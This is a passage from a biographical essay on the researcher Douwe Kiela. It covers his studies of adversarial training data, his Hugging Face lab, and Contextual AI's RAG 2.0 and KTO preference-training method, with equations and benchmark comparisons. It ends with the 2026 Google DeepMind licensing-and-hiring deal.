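Static benchmarks still become less useful over time. Epoch AI, a research group, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI judged this popular programming benchmark to have lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The fresh questions Kiela wanted would deal with the first problem. The second is a failure of the reliable marking that Bowman and Dahl asked for, and it could equally affect a benchmark with new questions.

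### Is adversarial data good for training?

Kiela hoped that the examples people wrote to expose a model's weaknesses would also be the best material for fixing those weaknesses. He co-wrote two studies of this in 2021, and their results seem to conflict.

For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned 741 workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model called ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups used the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The researchers then trained models on equal amounts of each kind of question.

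RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher on three adversarial tests when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary questions. The pattern mostly reversed on 12 other question-answering tests, where a BERT model trained on ordinary questions did significantly better on nine than one trained on adversarial questions.

Much of the harm seems to have come from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. On SQuAD, a reading test, BERT scored 56.4% after training on ordinary questions and 42.6% after training only on questions that had fooled it. It scored 51.9% after training on a random sample of everything the adversarial group had written. The groups had also written about different things. The ordinary development set had 148 questions starting with "when", while the set of questions that fooled BERT had 50. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers asked about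 them less. Bowman and Dahl had warned about this kind of gap.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, asked what would happen if the process ran much longer. They returned to the inference task and used just ten passages so that they could run 20 rounds. One group of workers wrote statements with no model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. To compare the results, researchers wrote about 1,000 test statements on the same ten passages without trying to fool any model.

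For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the regularly updated attack led with 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. By several measures, the updated attack had also produced more varied and complex sentences.

The two results conflict less than they first appear to. Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, and after one round Wallace and colleagues also found ordinary data better. Kaushik and colleagues tested their models on unfamiliar kinds of text, while Wallace and colleagues found their gain on passages the models had trained on. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside test sets, the models trained on the three kinds of data all did about as well as the model they had started from. Many rounds of attack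 can therefore teach a model a narrow subject thoroughly, but neither study shows that they make it more robust in general.

Kiela drew a stronger conclusion from the second study. He called it "the first proof that this method really works". He told Potts and Yu that the result needed more validation but that, if it held up, people should stop collecting data the ordinary way, because adversarial data was cheaper and helped models generalise better. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, so adversarial data was cheaper only in the sense that ordinary data had stopped helping. His claim about generalising goes beyond what the experiment found.

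### Hugging Face

Kiela moved to Hugging Face in January 2022 with a mandate to build a world-class research lab. He wanted a middle way between Facebook's approach and that of OpenAI and DeepMind. At Facebook, researchers chose their own projects, which he thought led to "way too much politics" as they competed for resources. He saw OpenAI and DeepMind as run from the top down, which he thought hampered creativity. At Hugging Face, a project would go ahead once enough people wanted to work on it together. By April, the research team had 25 to 30 people, in a company of about 130 spread over more than 20 countries.

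The lab had five projects. The first was BigScience, a large open collaboration that built the multilingual language model BLOOM. The second aimed to build a multimodal model, which the TWIML AI Podcast episode *Multimodal, Multi-Lingual NLP at Hugging Face with John Bohannon & Douwe Kiela* (2022) lists among the lab's "Grand Directions". The third, on agents that learn in simulated environments, returned to the proposal at the end of Kiela's thesis, and he called it a "moonshot". The fourth was on retrieval. The fifth brought together the company's AI ethics researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, who had helped devise model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and where it fails.

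Kiela's work on testing continued in a more practical form with *Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub* (von Werra, Tunstall and colleagues, 2022), on which he was last author. The team sampled two decades of papers from a leading language-processing conference and found that newer papers used more datasets and measures, but fewer of them checked whether a difference between models could be due to chance. The team released a free library, Evaluate, with over 50 standard tools for scoring models, comparing two models statistically and examining datasets. Each tool came with a page on its proper use and limits.

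A companion service let anyone run a test on the company's site without writing code. It covered over 75,000 models and 11,000 datasets. A model's owner could decide whether to display a result, but the proposal to add it stayed public either way. The service made scores easier to reproduce, but it didn't solve the problem of saturated tests. Most of the tools were for text, and few were designed for languages other than English. Hugging Face's current documentation page, *Evaluate on the Hub*, refers users to newer, more actively maintained approaches.

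### Stanford and his views in 2022

Kiela became an adjunct professor in Stanford's Symbolic Systems program in April 2022, according to The Org. The program combines computer science with philosophy, linguistics and psychology, and he had turned down a place there as a student. Stanford still listed him on its affiliated faculty and academic staff page around the 2024–25 academic year. A more recent profile by AI Engineer says only that he "has also served" in the post, so it is unclear whether he still holds it.

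In his conversation with Potts and Yu that month, Kiela said he liked the idea of an independent ethics review board for the whole field. He also wanted something simpler for working engineers, such as five rules to follow or a score with a minimum threshold, because nobody reads a model card that is too long. He wasn't sure that a number could capture ethics, and his own experience with benchmarks is a good reason for doubt, since engineers would learn to raise the score whether or not their models did less harm. The next month, his multimodal group took a different approach in Hugging Face's *Putting ethical principles at the core of the research lifecycle* (2022), writing down its principles at the start of the project.

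Potts thought central review was hard to get right and preferred that developers release their training data so outsiders could look for problems. Kiela agreed, and urged students not to "go the closed way", even if it paid better. But he was finding openness difficult in practice, because copyright made it hard to share a collection of images and the scale of BigScience made it impossible to guarantee clean data. Earlier developers had used crude filters to remove text containing words associated with pornography, including "gay", and their models did not learn what the word meant.

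A student asked for the odds that language models were conscious. Kiela answered that consciousness isn't defined well enough to say, and thought a recent public debate about "slightly conscious" models was a bit silly. If consciousness is a spectrum that includes snails, he said, then perhaps language models are on it, but so is a field of wheat. He thought people were confused because they readily see intentions in anything that uses language, even when the model is "just predicting the next word". This explains why people might be wrong to see a mind in a language model, but doesn't show that the model lacks one. By his own account, nobody could show that without a better definition of consciousness.

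He was more definite about deployment. People had accused him of under-hyping the field, and he thought developers needed to be much more careful about releasing systems whose biases and weaknesses they poorly understood. His example was banks using sentiment models that had learned nothing about finance because they were trained on film or restaurant reviews. He thought proper adversarial testing would probably have exposed the problem. Bowman and Dahl's objections have little force here, because such a bank needs to find out how its own model fails rather than get a fair ranking of models.

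## Contextual AI and the move to Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Kiela founded Contextual AI with Amanpreet Singh, who had worked at Facebook and Hugging Face and became the chief technology officer. They sought customers much like a bank whose AI model lacked financial knowledge. The company launched publicly that June with $20 million raised in a round led by Bain Capital Ventures. In August 2024 it raised another $80 million in a round led by Greycroft. It had roughly 50 employees by then, according to NVIDIA.

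The company described its aim as "artificial specialized intelligence", a play on artificial general intelligence. On this view, a business gains more from a system that can use its documents and does a few jobs well than from one with a little knowledge of everything. According to AI Engineer's summary of his views, Kiela thinks models can excel at coding or mathematics and still fail at a company's ordinary work because they lack its private knowledge. His example is an agent at the chipmaker Qualcomm that found an internal technical document the staff had overlooked.

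The company's customer list includes Qualcomm and the bank HSBC, according to AI Engineer's *Forget RAG Pipelines*. HSBC's venture arm had also invested in the 2024 round, so having HSBC as a customer is weaker evidence of demand than having Qualcomm.

### RAG 2.0

Most businesses that adopted RAG built it from ready-made parts that had not been trained together. Contextual AI's *Introducing RAG 2.0* compares the result to "Frankenstein's monster" because each part works but the whole works badly. RAG 2.0, which the company launched in 2024, trains the retriever and the language model as one system, so when an answer is wrong, the correction passes back through the language model to the retriever that chose the passages.

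The original RAG trained only part of the system jointly. RAG 2.0 extends joint training to every stage, from pretraining to final tuning on feedback. This requires access to a model's parameters, which rules out closed models like GPT-4, so Contextual AI built on open ones such as Llama and Mistral.

Contextual AI reported that its models beat ready-made RAG systems built on GPT-4 and on the best open models "by a large margin". The tests included Natural Questions, TriviaQA and FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances. The company chose the tests and built the rival systems itself, though it said it had made a significant effort to make them strong. The tests were also static benchmarks, which Kiela had called arbitrary two years earlier. In the 2020 experiments, training the retriever had added only about three points on Natural Questions, but RAG 2.0 trains more of the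 system, so it could gain more.

Kiela told NVIDIA that RAG 2.0 was roughly ten times as parameter-efficient as competing products, so a 7-billion-parameter model could perform as well as one with 70 billion. NVIDIA, an investor, published the claim without a test to support it.

### Learning from a thumbs up

The company's best-known research is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a way to train a model on people's reactions, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*. Such training usually uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, from which a person has picked the better one, as in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method from 2023. Businesses seldom have such pairs, but they often have customers' thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks on single answers, and the new method learns from those. Kawin Ethayarajh, who had earlier worked on Dynaboard, was an intern at Contextual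 AI, and Kiela was the paper's last author.

Both methods keep a fixed copy of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and compare it with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. The reward of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ measures how much more probable training has made it:

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

An answer whose probability hasn't changed has a reward of 0, and one that has become twice as probable has a reward of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. DPO widens the gap between the rewards of the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ by minimising

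$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,r(x,y_w)-\beta\,r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it does so. KTO has no second answer to compare with, so it uses a reference point $z_0$, which is the average reward of the model's own answers. The loss for one answer is

$$\text{good: }\ \lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big]\qquad\text{bad: }\ \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big]$$

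Good answers should become more probable than the model's general drift would make them, and bad answers should become less probable. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count, respectively.

Suppose a customer gives an answer a thumbs up, and $\beta$ and both weights are 1. Before training, $r$ and $z_0$ are both 0 and the loss is 0.5. If the answer becomes twice as probable while $z_0$ stays at 0, the loss falls to 0.33. After a thumbs down, the same change would have raised it to 0.67. Now suppose the liked answer becomes four times as probable, but the model has drifted enough to raise $z_0$ to $\log 2$. The loss is still 0.33, so the extra increase in probability has not reduced it further. The model has to learn what made this answer good, because a general change in its behaviour also raises the reference point.

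Calculating $z_0$ exactly would be slow because it would require generating new answers at every step. The researchers instead estimate it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt and averaging the rewards of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, they use zero.

KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. KTO keeps the reference point, but by default it weights gains and losses equally, and the recommended range gives good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues also replaced Kahneman and Tversky's curve with the logistic function, and they acknowledged that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge gambles. Prospect theory seems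 to have inspired the method more than it explains why the method works.

### KTO against DPO

In the main comparison, the researchers used each method to train the same 7-billion-parameter model, already tuned to follow instructions, on the same preference data. For KTO, they labelled the preferred answer in each pair good and the rejected answer bad. The scores are percentages.

| Test | No further training | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer from each pair |
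|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |

KTO did much better on mathematics and reasoning, even with half the data, and about the same on the other two. When GPT-4 judged the answers of other models, KTO alone beat DPO alone on Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia family. KTO still beat DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama when the data was lopsided, after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and raised the weight on the rest to 13.33.

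KTO's ability to outperform DPO on preference pairs was surprising, since separating the pairs discards information. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO benefits from ignoring some examples. The logistic curve is nearly flat at both ends, so an answer whose reward is very far from the reference point hardly affects training. This helps when people have marked a terrible answer as good by mistake, but hurts when the answer is good and merely hard to learn. They therefore expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent preferences and KTO on noisy ones.

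Their second explanation concerns disagreement between people. Suppose 60% prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. They proved that the best model under DPO can still give B more often if the original model was already much more likely to give B, whereas a KTO update with equal weights raises A relative to B. By their formula, with $\beta$ at the common setting of 0.1, the original model would have to be about 58 times as likely to give B as A. With a 51% majority, 1.5 times as likely is enough. KTO's advantage is therefore most likely to make a difference when opinion is almost evenly split, which is also when the choice between the answers matters least.

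Later comparisons are more mixed. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) tried a range of $\beta$ values for each method. KTO clearly beat DPO on a Pythia model trained on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. On a Mistral model trained on the same preference data as in the table above, DPO won on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, while KTO won on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The two methods performed almost equally well in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), which drew the training data for both from one pool of passing and failing programs.

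Other researchers have also tried to improve on how KTO treats extreme examples. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes Binary Classifier Optimization, which also learns from thumbs up and down, but its loss lets it keep learning from examples KTO would ignore. Ethayarajh and colleagues had tried a similarly shaped loss within KTO, and the mathematics score fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. Neither loss shape is likely to be best for all data. KTO is still most clearly useful in the case it was designed for, when a company has ratings of individual answers but no paired comparisons, because DPO can't use such ratings.

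### Charts, tests and products

Kiela also kept working on evaluation. In 2023 he and his colleagues published a chart that put a range of benchmarks on one scale, with human performance as a common line. It showed newer benchmarks reaching saturation faster than older ones. The chart was widely reused, including by the statistics site Our World in Data, often to show how fast AI was improving. It does show that, but Kiela's own work on Adversarial NLI is a reason not to treat scores above the human line as proof of human ability.

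The company's LMUnit is a language model that scores an answer against "unit tests", a programming term for small checks of one thing at a time. For an answer about a contract, someone might write "Does it give the notice period?" and "Does it cite the clause?" The separate scores show what went wrong, which a single overall grade doesn't. But people still have to think of the right tests, and the model can make mistakes in scoring them.

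Contextual AI opened its platform to all customers in January 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In March it released its Grounded Language Model, built to keep to the documents it is given. The company said the model reached 88% factual accuracy, ahead of major competitors (VentureBeat, *Contextual AI's new AI model crushes GPT-4o in accuracy*). That is still roughly one failure in eight, which is a high rate for a bank or an engineering firm.

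Agent Composer followed in January 2026, making RAG one step in a longer process. Developers use it to link searches, calls to other software and written answers into a workflow, by drawing a diagram or writing a configuration file. An engineer could use it to build an agent that investigates error logs, for instance.

### Is retrieval obsolete?

By 2025 people were regularly declaring RAG dead because models could accept such long inputs that a user might paste in all the documents, and because standards such as the Model Context Protocol let models connect directly to outside tools and databases. Kiela replied that year that these complement retrieval rather than replace it.

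Kiela seems clearly right about tool connections. A model that calls a search tool, reads the results and writes an answer is doing retrieval-augmented generation, whatever the connection is called. With a tool connection, the model can also decide when to search and can search again.

Long inputs are a more serious challenge, and whether they can replace retrieval depends on the size of the collection. The 2020 Wikipedia index held about 2.1 billion words. A model that reads two million tokens at once, or around 1.5 million words, could take in less than a thousandth of that, and would have to process its whole input for every question. For a single contract, though, pasting in the whole text is simpler and avoids the risk that a retriever will miss the important clause.

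Contextual AI's own test is weaker evidence for this than its reported results suggest. The company hid biographical facts in up to two million tokens of text and reported that RAG 2.0 was more accurate than models with long inputs and used much less computing power. But it ran GPT-4 Turbo, the only long-input model in the test, on no more than 32,000 tokens. Above that length, it compared RAG 2.0 only with another retrieval system.

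Since then, both Kiela and companies that sell retrieval have moved away from the simple version, in which a system searches once and then answers. In March 2026, on S&P Global's *Next in Tech* (2026), he discussed "context engineering", the broader job of choosing what information an agent receives. That September, the Software Engineering Daily podcast episode *Moving Beyond RAG with Precomputed Context* (2026) featured Jörg Schad of Pinecone, which sells databases for RAG. The programme's introduction lists the standard method's faults as irrelevant results, repeated work and different answers to the same question. The proposed remedy is to prepare some of the context in advance. Pinecone has a commercial interest in promoting new methods, but the faults are real. Preparing context in advance still involves selecting from documents, so Kiela's defence of retrieval has held up better than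 the original method.

### The Google DeepMind deal

On 19 May 2026, news outlets reported that Google DeepMind would hire more than 20 Contextual AI researchers, including Kiela, and license the company's technology. Reuters put the payment at $80 million to $90 million, while Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) gave roughly $100 million. Both relied on anonymous sources, and Google declined to comment to Reuters. Both figures are close to the $100 million that Contextual AI had raised in its two funding rounds, but far below the $2.4 billion that Google paid in 2025 in a similar deal with Windsurf, a maker of coding tools.

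Such deals are known as acquihires. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer gains control of a company, and US antitrust regulators may have to review the deal before the purchase. Here Google paid for a licence and offered people jobs without buying a controlling stake. Neither step requires a review. Regulators increasingly see this as a way around the merger rules. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, told Reuters in March 2026 that efforts to avoid scrutiny in this way were a "red flag".

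The objection has merit, because a startup that loses its chief executive and much of its research staff is a weaker competitor regardless of who owns it. But the buyer also gets less than in a takeover, since employees can leave. For example, Noam Shazeer returned to Google in 2024 through a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, and was leaving again by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

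Kiela is now a research scientist director at Google DeepMind. Contextual AI still exists, and AI Engineer reports that the remaining product team was to stay under interim chief executive Jay Chen. The handover may have come before the deal became public. Kiela was still chief executive on the S&P Global podcast of 3 March, but Neo4j's *Emil Eifrem at HumanX 2026*, a conference notice that seems to predate the May reports, already lists Chen as chief executive. It is unclear whether Singh also moved to Google DeepMind, as Reuters did not name him among those who did.

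### Risk and policy since 2023

Since 2023, Kiela has said little in public about catastrophic risk or regulation, and he has not prominently returned to his 2016 argument about testing agents in virtual worlds. He has been clearer about openness. In a Stanford Daily interview published in April 2023, he stressed the importance of open academic research on language models. The interview was about Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from Meta's LLaMA model for less than $600.

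In the KTO paper, Kiela and his co-authors warned more specifically that the people who supply feedback don't represent the wider population, and that KTO settles disagreements in the majority's favour, which is unfair under many theories of fairness. They also feared a loop in which models shape users' tastes and are then trained on them, making those tastes more alike. But simple marks are cheap to collect, which could make it easier to hear from neglected groups and to give different users different models.

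His advice on deployment has changed in emphasis. In 2022 he wanted developers to be much more careful about releasing systems they poorly understood. By AI Engineer's account, he now favours putting a system in front of real users early, because controlled pilots miss practical problems. The two positions are compatible if the first users are a company's own employees, who can check an answer against its source. He also asks for audit trails and for claims backed by documents, so that people can find and investigate serious errors. Those safeguards work less well when an agent acts on its answer before anyone reads it.
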